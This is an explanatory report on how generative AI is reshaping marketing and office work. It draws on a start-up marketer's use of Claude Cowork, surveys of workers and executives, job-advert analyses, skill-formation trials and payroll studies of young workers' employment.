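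The job also covers more specialities. Austin Lau, who used to ask engineers for tools and now builds them himself, told his employer, Anthropic, that growth marketing was becoming "almost like a product manager" role because marketers can now build products as well as run campaigns. But Anthropic sells the AI, so a marketer at an ordinary start-up is a better guide to what the job involves.

### A week in a one-person marketing department

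In *Head of Product Marketing at SaaS startup on automating product marketing*, Asplund interviewed the only marketer at a start-up that sells software to retailers. The marketer has six colleagues in sales and customer support, and does most of her work with Claude Cowork.

Every week Cowork posts two reports to the company's Slack. One collects industry news from newsletters, YouTube and Reddit, with bullet points on what it means for retailers. The other lists retailers that have recently advertised for a director of search or someone more senior, so the salespeople know whom to approach. The marketer has Cowork link to each advert as proof that the job exists.

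Almost everything else needs a person to check it first.

| Work | Who sees it | Check before it goes out |
|---|---|---|
| News and job openings in Slack | Colleagues | None, though she glances at the links afterward |
| Social media posts | The public | She reads them all, and a designer adjusts images |
| Product screenshots | Possible customers | A person removes customers' names, logos and revenue |
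| Monthly report | The chief executive | She compares the main figures with the sales records |

She can't take back a claim once a customer has read it, though she can delete a bad bullet point from Slack. Claude once planned a summer of social media posts for her. Her company sells AI that writes content for retailers, but some of the posts warned retailers not to rely on AI for all their content. She asked Claude for the source of the advice, which turned out to be a Reddit post. Another time, Cowork based its analysis of a competitor on the competitor's own pages about why it was better. She added a step that makes Cowork check her company's product documents first. Someone who didn't know the product could have missed both mistakes.

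But her rule has gaps. Salespeople act on the list of job openings immediately, so an error in an internal report can still reach a customer. In the monthly report, she checks the revenue figures but is more willing to trust Claude's explanations of why customers leave, even though a wrong explanation is much harder to spot than a wrong number. She finds these explanations more useful than those from the salespeople, who usually cite price or a competitor.

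Maintaining the system is also part of the job. Cowork keeps no memory between sessions, so she keeps files that describe the company, its tone and its customers' problems, and updates them as the product changes. When a report goes wrong, she has to work out which step failed. She would like to build a tool that plans how to approach each potential customer, but hasn't yet, and nobody else at the company builds such tools.

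### Work that used to go to a colleague

The start-up's marketer does research that a larger company might give to an analyst. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) suggests that this kind of change is fairly common. In July 2026, the research organisation asked 1,106 employed Americans about ten office tasks. One in five said AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to hand to a coworker or contractor. The most common such task was analysing data, which 7.1% named, followed by reading work documents (5.7%) and maintaining records (5.3%).

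These answers come from the people who used to delegate the work, so they don't show what happened to the people who did it. A manager who no longer asks an assistant to summarise one document a month counts the same as one who no longer needs a full-time contractor.

AI usually does only part of a task. It takes over most often in software design, where 10% of the workers who do this task said AI did all or nearly all of it. When AI did most or all of a task, workers saved time in 53% of cases, compared with 37% when it did part. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before.

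Workers used 66% of AI outputs with minor edits or none, and heavily reworked only 5%. So reviewing is often quick, either because the output is good or because people don't look closely. The second explanation is also plausible, since many workers in Glean's survey admitted they sometimes deliver work they can't explain.

### What employers ask for in job adverts

If AI is changing jobs, employers should be advertising different jobs or describing the same ones differently. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) separated these two changes in a sample of 9.4 million American job adverts from January 2021 to June 2025.

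One language model extracted three to ten tasks from each advert. Another judged whether generative AI could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering quality. A task scores 1 if an ordinary AI tool can do this, 0.5 if the tool would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. The advert's exposure to AI is the average of these scores, with tasks that need specialised skills counting double. An advert for a shop assistant scored 0.07, and one for a technical consultant scored 0.87.

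The researchers then grouped the adverts by occupation, industry and seniority. If *w* is a group's share of all adverts in 2021, *E* is its average exposure that year, and Δ means the change since then, the change in overall exposure is

Σ Δ*w* × *E* + Σ *w* × Δ*E* + Σ Δ*w* × Δ*E*.

The first sum is reallocation, a change in which jobs employers advertise. The second is redesign, a change in the tasks within those jobs. The third is the extra effect when both happen in the same group.

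Suppose half of all job adverts are for copywriters, with an AI exposure of 0.8, and half are for event managers, with an exposure of 0.4. The average is 0.6. Later, 40% are for copywriters, whose exposure has fallen to 0.7 because employers now ask them to interview customers as well. The other 60% are for event managers, whose exposure is still 0.4, so the average is now 0.52. Reallocation contributed −0.04 to the change, redesign −0.05, and the interaction between the two +0.01.

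In the real data, average exposure peaked at 0.415 in early 2022, fell to 0.378 during 2023, and then partly recovered. The table shows how much each kind of change contributed from the third quarter of 2023 onward, counting the size of every movement regardless of direction.

| Adverts | Reallocation | Redesign | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52% | 39% | 9% |
| Junior | 60% | 18% | 22% |
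| Intermediate | 48% | 45% | 7% |
| Senior | 71% | 24% | 5% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that senior jobs changed mainly through reallocation, while junior jobs changed through a broader mix. The junior result depends on the last column, because redesign alone accounts for a smaller share among junior adverts than among senior ones. Employers often changed the number of junior adverts and their tasks at the same time, for example by advertising more of a junior job while removing tasks that AI could speed up. The split by seniority is rough, because about 87% of adverts didn't clearly state a level and the researchers counted all of these as intermediate.

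AI can't have started all of these changes, because reallocation away from exposed senior jobs began in the second quarter of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Rising interest rates are another possible cause, since many exposed jobs are in rate-sensitive industries such as finance and information. When the researchers compared adverts only within the same industry, reallocation shrank but redesign stayed about the same. Redesign is therefore better evidence that employers are adapting to AI, although an employer can rewrite an advert without changing the job much.

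### Why European workers report little change

Workers themselves have noticed less change. *From Exposure to Adoption* uses a survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, most of whom answered in the first half of 2024. Respondents reported whether technology had removed some of their tasks or created new ones. Generative AI users were 13 percentage points more likely than similar non-users to report lost tasks and 10 points more likely to report new ones.

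But people whose jobs were already changing may have been quicker to try AI. To allow for this, Golo Henseke, who conducted the study, grouped computer users by country and broad occupation. He then predicted each group's AI use from how much AI could help with its work and how common AI was among other workers in the country. This predicted AI use had no detectable effect on lost or new tasks.

The margin of error is too wide to rule out a large effect. If everyone in a group used AI, the share reporting new tasks could be anywhere from 20 percentage points lower to 40 points higher than if nobody did.

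The American and European findings are compatible, partly because only 12% of the European workers used generative AI when surveyed, and the American adverts run a year later. The adverts were also aimed at new hires, while the survey covered everyone, including people who had done the same job for 20 years.

The change in the adverts was also small, with average exposure falling from 0.404 before ChatGPT to 0.389 after it. If each advert listed seven equally important tasks, a fall of that size, even if redesign caused all of it, would be like replacing one task that AI can speed up with one that it can't in one of every ten adverts. Few workers would mention such a small change in a survey.

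A job can also change a great deal while its list of tasks stays the same. The start-up's marketer still researches competitors, writes posts and reports to the chief executive, so she could truthfully say that AI had removed none of her tasks. *From Exposure to Adoption* also cites Danish research in which about 8% of chatbot users had new tasks because of AI, rising to 17% where employers promoted its use. New tasks seem to appear mainly where an employer sets out to change the work.

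### Whether the work gets better or just more intense

People who welcome these changes say that AI takes over the tedious parts of a job and makes the rest more satisfying. Suh and Oh's survey of South Korean workers gives some support to this view. Workers who saved more time with AI were more satisfied with their jobs, even when they produced no more than before.

Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, found something less pleasant at an American technology company with 200 employees. Ye spent eight months observing how people there used AI, and the researchers described the results in *Harvard Business Review* in 2026. They also interviewed employees more than 40 times. AI had not freed up time. Ye told Laura Counts, who writes for the university's business school, that work had become more intense in three ways:

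- People took on work that used to belong to someone else, or that nobody would have attempted.
- They sent prompts during lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so they had fewer real breaks.
- They kept several pieces of work going at once, with AI running in the background while they did something else.

Often nobody had asked them to do this. Ye warns that extra effort can become the new standard, which pushes people to take on still more. Constant switching and too little rest can also impair judgement and cause mistakes, which is a particular problem in a job that consists largely of judging what AI produces.

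These people had mixed feelings about the extra work, though an employer might say they chose it and enjoyed it. Ye reports that they talked about momentum and new abilities while they were working with AI, but sounded less happy when they looked back on the job as a whole, and described feeling busier, more stretched or less able to switch off. The study covers only one company, and a technology firm where everyone has AI tools may attract people who like to work this way. It had no comparison group, so it can't show how busy they would have been without AI.

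*Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) reports survey results from public employees in several countries. Around 80% of those who used generative AI said it had made them more productive, and about 30% said it had increased how much others expected of them. In South Africa, where users were most positive, more than 70% said AI had changed the scope of their daily work, compared with about 40% elsewhere.

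The Korean and Berkeley findings may differ because the two groups did different kinds of work. Many of the Korean workers may have had a fixed amount to deliver, whereas a growth marketer can always test another ad. Small marketing teams are therefore probably more like the technology company in the Berkeley study, especially if their managers measure them by output.

Much also depends on which tasks AI takes. Suh and Oh point out that workers gain less from saved time if AI does the work they found fulfilling. A copywriter who loved writing may not enjoy correcting drafts all day, even with a raise like the one Klarna gave its remaining staff. In customer service, *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) suggests that AI may handle the easy calls and leave people with the harder, more draining ones. It treats this as something to monitor because there is little Indian evidence so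 far.

Ye and Ranganathan suggest that companies set limits on how people work with AI. A team could pause before a major decision to hear one argument against it, deal with non-urgent AI output in batches, and set aside time to talk to colleagues.

### How juniors can learn to review AI's work

The start-up's marketer could spot Claude's mistakes because she knew her product and had done this kind of work herself. She thinks nobody should build an agent for a process they have never done by hand. Yet the tasks that once gave beginners this experience are among the easiest to automate. MediaPost, a trade publication, lists research summaries, slide decks and early drafts of copy as work that companies used to give new recruits and now give AI. Pat Murphy, who runs a consultancy for advertisers, told MediaPost that the biggest risk was that career ladders would quietly disappear.

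Managers seem more willing to automate standardised junior tasks than ones that need judgement. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity. A random half read about standardised junior tasks, such as maintaining data or doing simple research, while the rest read about junior tasks that need judgement, such as preparing individual recommendations. Managers then rated how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring a junior, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.2 for standardised tasks and about half a point lower for tasks that need judgement.

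A score of 3.2 is barely above the middle of the scale, and respondents to a hypothetical question aren't committing to act on their answers. But McKinsey Quarterly cites a March 2026 survey of about 1,500 executives and senior talent leaders, in which a third reported that AI had already reduced the basic tasks from which juniors learn.

Juniors can skip the routine work and begin with judgement only if they can learn that judgement some other way, since beginners usually lack it. The World Economic Forum (2026) suggests that new recruits monitor AI output and pass difficult cases to experts. MarTech's *AI is reshaping what entry-level marketing work looks like* similarly describes junior marketers becoming "AI auditors", but adds that they will need critical reasoning and contextual judgement.

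Experiments on learning suggest that people can build skills while using AI if they keep doing the thinking themselves. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several trials with apparently conflicting results. Software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz than those who learned without it, and they weren't significantly faster. In another trial, with 211 participants, those given access to AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it, and most of the gain remained a week later.

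In the second trial, the people who gained most had asked the AI to explain things. Those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had the tool. The engineers who asked the AI questions also learned more than those who handed it their work. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the keenest learners may simply have chosen the better method.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) varied the cost of asking AI for help with logic puzzles. People asked more often when the cost was lower. Those who asked did worse once the AI was gone, while those who put more effort into solving puzzles themselves improved more. This is a concern for offices, where asking AI for help costs an employee almost nothing.

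Teachers can design AI tools that avoid some of this. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that tools designed by course instructors raised students' results by 0.32 standard deviations, mostly in supervised paper exams. An employer could borrow the idea by having a junior marketer write an ad before seeing the AI's version, then explain which is better and why. That takes longer than approving the AI's draft, so a manager has to allow time for it as training.

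Much of a good reviewer's judgement is tacit, meaning that people learn it by working beside someone who has it, unlike the knowledge tested in exams, which a teacher can put into words. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models what happens when automation changes who works with whom. In the model, novices do routine work for an expert and eventually become as skilled as that expert. The best experts have more applicants than places. Novices have no savings and their wages can't go below zero, so they can't pay for a place and can offer only their labour, which automation makes less valuable.

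Output rises at first because machines do the routine work better. But the best experts need fewer novices for each project, and some novices learn from weaker experts instead. Skills then spread more slowly, even if the number of junior jobs stays the same.

Automation can also increase the number of novices who learn from top experts. Suppose a leading expert runs one project with four novices, and automation cuts the number needed to two per project. If it also saves the expert enough time to run three projects, six novices will learn from the expert instead of four. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the pessimistic case better, but acknowledges that nobody has yet tracked where the affected juniors go.

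By this reasoning, nobody gets trained in a function staffed by one person, however good that person is. A team of one expert and two juniors would cost more, but the expert might pass on more judgement than was possible before AI. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior software developers, most said that learning with AI tended to be shallower. Yet in 12 of 13 accounts, they no longer needed to ask senior colleagues about syntax or which library to use. Their remaining questions concerned business rules, project conventions and the design of the whole system. Juniors learn judgement by asking such questions, provided a senior colleague is there to answer them.

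Experienced people may need practice too. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study of doctors who use colonoscopies to look for growths that can turn into cancer. Working without AI, the doctors found growths in 28.4% of examinations before their hospitals introduced it and in 22.4% afterward. Other things may have changed too, so AI might not have been the cause. If it was, a company that depends on one experienced reviewer should have that person do some of the work without AI.

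## What has happened to headcount across many firms

A company can train fewer beginners without dismissing anyone, so the change is easier to see in national data than in one firm's account. Surveys of executives show what managers believe AI has done to their headcount, while payroll and household records show how headcount changed but not why.

### What executives report

Few executives think AI has changed how many people they employ. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment over the previous three years. Over the next three years, the executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% on average, or three to four jobs in a firm of 500.

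American finance chiefs gave a similar answer in early 2026, in a study of nearly 750 executives based on the CFO Survey, which Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. On average, they expected AI to reduce headcount by about 0.4% during the year, or roughly 500,000 jobs if the whole economy followed. An average like this can hide large cuts at a few companies. The same 0.4% would result if every firm of 250 people lost one, or if one firm in 25 cut a tenth of its staff and the others made no change.

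In the New York Fed's August 2025 survey of firms in its region, only 1% of service firms said they had laid people off because of AI in the previous six months, down from 10% a year earlier. Far more firms had retrained employees.

These results fit the Census data, in which 2% of firms said AI had reduced employment. But marketing leaders report cuts much more often (17% in Spencer Stuart's survey). Company size probably explains part of the difference, since Spencer Stuart found more cuts at the largest companies. A department can also shrink while the company's total headcount stays the same.

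Executives can easily remember a layoff, but they may not think of a post they never created. Their answers are therefore evidence against the claim that AI is already shrinking firms through dismissals, but are much weaker evidence about avoided hiring. They give some support to the case for keeping staff, though "no change" could also mean that the firm barely uses AI.

Few workers report losing jobs to AI, either. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, commissioned by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon and conducted in July and August 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job due to AI since 2023, a question that gave the automation of a previous job's tasks as an example. About 6% said they had got a job that did not exist before AI, and 9% credited AI with a promotion or other advancement.

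In a workforce of about 160 million, 3% would be nearly five million people, but employers had announced only around 200,000 AI layoffs since the start of 2025. Many workers may be wrong about why they lost a job, and many small employers never announce their layoffs. The survey's 3% is also based on fewer than 40 people.

### Young workers in jobs that AI can do

The most detailed American payroll study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), first published in August 2025 and revised a year later. It uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for over 26 million workers. The main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, all at firms with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026.

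The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with. Overall, employment in the most exposed group rose by about 4% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, slightly less than the 6% rise for the whole sample.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by about 10% in the other three. If each set of jobs had started with 100 young workers, the exposed jobs would now have 89 and the others 110. The difference of 21 is 19% of 110, which is the study's headline shortfall. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

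The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left their employers fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones, which is the opposite of what layoffs would produce. Base pay hardly changed, though ADP's figures for it exclude bonuses and commissions, which are a large part of many salespeople's income.

Lower hiring quickly reduces the number of workers aged 22 to 25 at a firm, because about a quarter of them turn 26 each year and the firm has to hire others to keep the number steady. If it permanently hires 10% fewer young people, it will end up with about 10% fewer young employees without dismissing anyone.

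A general slowdown in hiring could also explain the gap without AI. Many exposed jobs require a degree, so people start them at 22 or later, and a slowdown hits these new workers hard. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap is similar in jobs that don't require a degree. They also see it among 18-to-21-year-olds, although that group is smaller and its numbers fluctuate more.

### Where marketing and sales jobs fit

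The most exposed of the five groups includes market research analysts and marketing specialists, public relations specialists, customer service representatives and human resources specialists. The second most exposed group includes graphic designers and marketing, sales, advertising and human resources managers. The study charts the employment of marketing and sales managers separately, but its regressions estimate changes for whole exposure groups.

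The table shows how employment changed between November 2022 and June 2026, in percentage points relative to the least exposed group. It uses a smaller sample of firms with records since 2018. The last two columns compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates.

| Age | Second most exposed group | Most exposed group | Second most exposed, similar education | Most exposed, similar education |
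|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −14.5 | −17.9 | −6.5 | −9.1 |
| 26–30 | −6.4 | −4.8 | −6.6 | −4.5 |
| 35–40 | +0.3 | +0.1 | +1.5 | +1.3 |
| 41–49 | +6.5 | +3.1 | +3.5 | 0.0 |

In the group of jobs that includes marketing managers, employment grew faster than in the least exposed jobs for people in their forties, but lagged well behind for people in their early twenties. This looks more like a function losing its beginners than one shrinking to a few people. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of employment in November 2022, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates its results monthly. If marketing has the same share, 74 of every 1,000 marketers are in that age group, and a relative fall of 14.5% would be about 11 people.

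Employment seems to depend on how people in an occupation use AI, as well as on how much of the work AI could do. The researchers used Anthropic's records of conversations with Claude to separate automation, where people hand over a task, from complementary use, where they work on it with the AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, a one-standard-deviation increase in automation went with a fall in employment of about ten percentage points. There was no such link for complementary use, and more of it went with a slight rise in employment among workers over 40.

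In the study, marketing managers are an example of an occupation with little automation in the March 2025 records and much complementary use in the later ones. Sales managers, by contrast, are among the most automated occupations in the later records. Marketing managers may therefore be safer than their exposure ranking suggests. But a copywriter or analyst in the same department might use AI completely differently, and these measures describe Claude's users, who are not typical of all workers.

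### Education, remote work and the pandemic

Controlling for education weakens the result more than controlling for any other factor the researchers tested. When they compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the estimate for young workers in the most exposed jobs roughly halves, from −17.9 points to −9.1, with a margin of error that runs from a fall of about 19 points to a rise of about one. For the group that includes marketing managers, the estimate of −6.5 points is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

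One interpretation is that something other than AI harmed the prospects of young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But adjusting for education could also remove part of AI's effect, because language models are good at the kind of knowledge colleges teach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a plausible range.

Peter John Lambert, an economist at the University of Warwick, and his co-author Yannick Schindler think remote work explains the decline in early-career hiring better than AI does. Many jobs that AI can help with can also be done from home, where beginners get less help from colleagues. The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring* reports that the apparent effect of AI largely disappears once the analysis includes remote work.

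In the ADP data, adjusting for remote work with Lambert and Schindler's measure changes the estimate for the most exposed young workers only from −17.9 to −15.2 points. Lambert and Schindler use online job adverts and professional profiles and classify workers as junior by role, while the ADP study uses payrolls and classifies them by age. A 40-year-old who starts in a junior role counts as junior only under Lambert and Schindler's method.

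Interest rates matter less than either of these in the ADP data. They rose sharply in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, but adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to them leaves the estimate almost unchanged at −17.8. However, the sensitivity measure predates 2020 and mostly captures effects on goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the damage higher rates did to office jobs.

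The pandemic is harder to rule out as an explanation. Employment of young people in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs up to mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall returned relative employment to its 2018 and 2019 level, and it then kept falling for more than three years, by about another 17 points. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that with the fullest set of controls the fall becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and that other causes probably explain the earlier part.

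Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, point to similar relative declines during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, before generative AI existed. They also cite the Danish study's finding that jobs for young people did not decline faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use.

ADP's customers are not typical of the whole economy. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, compared with 13.2 points at ADP's firms. But in professional, information and financial services the two sources nearly agree, at 21.3 and 23.1 points. Most of the disagreement comes from education, health care and public administration. The finding is therefore more convincing for the kind of office work that corporate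 functions do than for jobs in general.

Government payroll records point in the same direction. Meng and Chen report that Tucker, a Census Bureau researcher, found a 12.4% relative decline among 22-to-24-year-olds in AI-exposed industries up to mid-2025, and attributed up to a quarter of it to interest rates. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of their August revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say they can't yet tell how much of the gap AI caused. They also say the estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they set up the analysis.

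The payroll evidence somewhat supports the view that functions can shrink, because it shows firms managing with fewer beginners in jobs exposed to AI. But experienced employees have kept their jobs, so it doesn't support the idea that functions are shrinking to a few people. The evidence is also consistent with firms moving staff to new work, although payroll records don't show what the employees who stayed now do.

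### How a study can find nothing and still miss a real loss

Most studies that compare all workers in exposed and unexposed jobs find no clear difference in employment. People often take this as proof that AI has not reduced employment, but a study can also find no significant effect because its estimate is too imprecise to detect one. Meng and Chen asked how large a job loss these studies could have missed.

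In a deliberately extreme starting benchmark, employers turn every hour that AI saves into less employment. Workers used AI for 4.1% to 6.3% of their hours between late 2024 and mid-2026, and said it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. The benchmark is *S*/*H*, where *H* is the share of hours people work with AI and *S* is the share they save. It comes to about 0.36, or a little over a third of an hour saved for each hour of AI use.

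The researchers then estimated how strongly employment had actually responded. In their model,

change in employment = −*q* × share of hours worked with AI,

where employment is measured in logarithms, which for small changes are close to percentages. If *q* is 0, AI use has no effect on employment. If *q* is 0.36, employers have converted all the saved time into lower employment.

They estimated *q* by rerunning two published comparisons of more and less exposed occupations with data from the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate the American unemployment rate. One comparison is from the Budget Lab at Yale, and the other is from Chandar, one of the ADP study's researchers.

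| Comparison | Change in exposed jobs relative to others | 95% interval | Highest *q* the data allow | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget Lab, early 2022 to early 2026 | +1.3% | −5.0% to +7.6% | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Chandar, late 2022 to early 2025 | +0.6% | −4.9% to +6.3% | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Budget Lab method, 2015 to 2019 | +0.8% | −5.0% to +6.1% | – | – |

In the Budget Lab comparison, employment grew slightly faster in exposed jobs than in other jobs, but the interval includes a fall of 5%. By simple proportion, a *q* of 0.36 would produce a fall of about 4.6%, which is just inside the interval. The data are therefore compatible with employers having cut nobody, and also with their having used every saved hour to reduce the number of jobs.

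A rough calculation shows that a study could easily miss such a loss. An interval this wide implies a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points. If the true effect was a fall of 4.6% and errors followed a bell curve, only about three in ten studies of this size would find a statistically significant decline.

The last row of the table covers years when generative AI was not in use. Its interval is almost as wide, so ordinary differences between occupations create most of the uncertainty. More precise data and better measures of who uses AI would help. Meng and Chen also tested 686 occupations with a government survey of employers. They calculated that the standard error would have to fall by 51% to 64% before that test could rule out their benchmark.

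The job losses that the null results leave open could still be large in absolute terms. If AI saves about 2% of all hours and about 160 million Americans work, converting all the saved time into job cuts would eliminate around three million jobs. The null results do rule out much larger losses. For example, they are incompatible with employers cutting an hour of employment for every hour that someone works with AI (a *q* of 1).

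Meng and Chen's limits depend on several assumptions, including that AI use rises in proportion to an occupation's measured exposure. They chose some of their methods after seeing the results, and the margins are thin. In an earlier version, one variant of the Budget Lab comparison ruled out full conversion, but that conclusion reversed when they ran about two million simulations instead of 499. Meng and Chen also do not show that any jobs were lost.

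Null results of this kind therefore support the sceptics more than anyone else, since they contradict forecasts that AI would already have eliminated most office jobs. But they can't show that firms have kept everyone whose time AI saved.

### The missing white-collar jobs

Another approach is to compare employment with its earlier growth trend. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a November study by the Burning Glass Institute, which analyses the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The study found that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million (4.5%) fewer than the 33.4 million it would have if the growth trend from 2005 to 2019 had continued.

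These jobs are missing mainly because firms didn't hire, according to the study. White-collar employment has also fallen outright, by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. In the year to June 2026, the share of job adverts aimed at beginners was 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries where AI is widespread, but barely changed across the wider economy.

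The size of the shortfall depends on the years used for the trend. Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, gets a figure twice as large in *Three Million Missing Jobs*. He extends the 1.9% annual growth of finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services from 2015 to 2019. His shortfall of 3 million jobs is about 8% of the trend level, which implies a trend level of around 37 million, so his figure must also cover a somewhat larger group of workers.

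Assuming half a percentage point more growth a year from 2019 to 2026 raises the trend by about 3.5%, or more than a million jobs in a group of this size. Those jobs exist only in the comparison with the trend. Nobody lost them or saw them advertised, and assuming slower growth would make them disappear.

AI can't explain the whole shortfall. The same office sectors have cut jobs on net for three years, and Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) notes that the decline began long before recent advances in AI. The Burning Glass and RAISE US researchers name higher interest rates and the reversal of heavy hiring during the pandemic as other possible causes. The study of American job adverts also found that employers were advertising fewer of the senior jobs most exposed to AI months before ChatGPT came out.

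The decline is still unusual. According to Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026), large parts of the economy have often shed jobs while the overall labour market stayed healthy, but the sectors losing jobs this time normally add them. One would expect this if many companies were letting their corporate functions shrink as Klarna did, but also after several years of overhiring followed by expensive credit. The total therefore supports the view that functions can shrink, but does not establish whether AI is the reason.

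### Marketing departments and agencies

The CMO Survey found that marketing departments have, on average, grown more slowly but not shrunk, and Gartner found that labour's share of marketing budgets rose in 2026. Neither result suggests that AI has already replaced a large part of these departments.

The mix of junior and senior staff could still have changed without affecting the averages. A department that stops replacing juniors and hires one experienced specialist can have fewer people and a higher wage bill. In the ADP results, employment in marketing's exposure group fell among the youngest workers and rose among people in their forties, which fits this pattern. But pay rises, or departments taking work back from agencies, would explain the budget figures equally well.

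If companies used AI to bring work in-house, the larger job losses would appear at agencies. WPP, one of the largest advertising groups, had about 108,000 employees at the end of 2024 and about 104,000 six months later. Omnicom announced in December 2025 that it would cut around 4,000 jobs after buying its rival Interpublic. But WPP had lost major clients, and a merger creates duplicate finance and management jobs whether or not the company uses AI. The cuts at these two groups therefore don't establish that marketers with AI tools took over the work.

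The evidence suggests that marketing departments are changing gradually rather than collapsing to one or two people. It is weakest on agencies, because surveys of marketing leaders give conflicting results on whether companies are taking work back from agencies.

### Why counts of layoffs miss these losses

Suppose a retailer with 20 marketers starts using AI agents. It cancels two planned hires and spends less on its agency. The agency then does not replace three employees who resign, and it stops giving work to two freelancers. The two companies now employ or contract seven fewer people than they otherwise would have, but neither has laid anyone off.

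| What happens | Count of layoffs | Retailer's headcount | National payroll employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The retailer cancels two planned posts | Nothing | No change | No change, but two below trend |
| The agency doesn't replace three people | Nothing | No change | Falls by three |
| The agency drops two self-employed freelancers | Nothing | No change | No change |

The retailer could truthfully tell a researcher that AI had not reduced its headcount. The agency might say the same of its own headcount, because it saw only that a client spent less. Only the retailer knows that it spent less because of AI, and it has no reason to record what happened at the agency.

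Payroll studies capture more of this than layoff counts do, but they also have gaps. The main ADP sample excludes part-time and temporary staff, as well as firms that didn't stay in the data throughout, such as a small agency that closed in 2024. Adding such firms or workers back gives similar results overall, but very few firms in the sample have fewer than ten employees, and many marketing agencies are that small. Payroll data also excludes self-employed freelancers.

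Trends in sector employment include small agencies, but a job that moves to another sector can look like a job lost. If a car maker hires two designers to do work that its agency used to do, two jobs move from professional services to manufacturing. Levanon's figure would then show two more missing white-collar jobs, although two designers are still doing the work.
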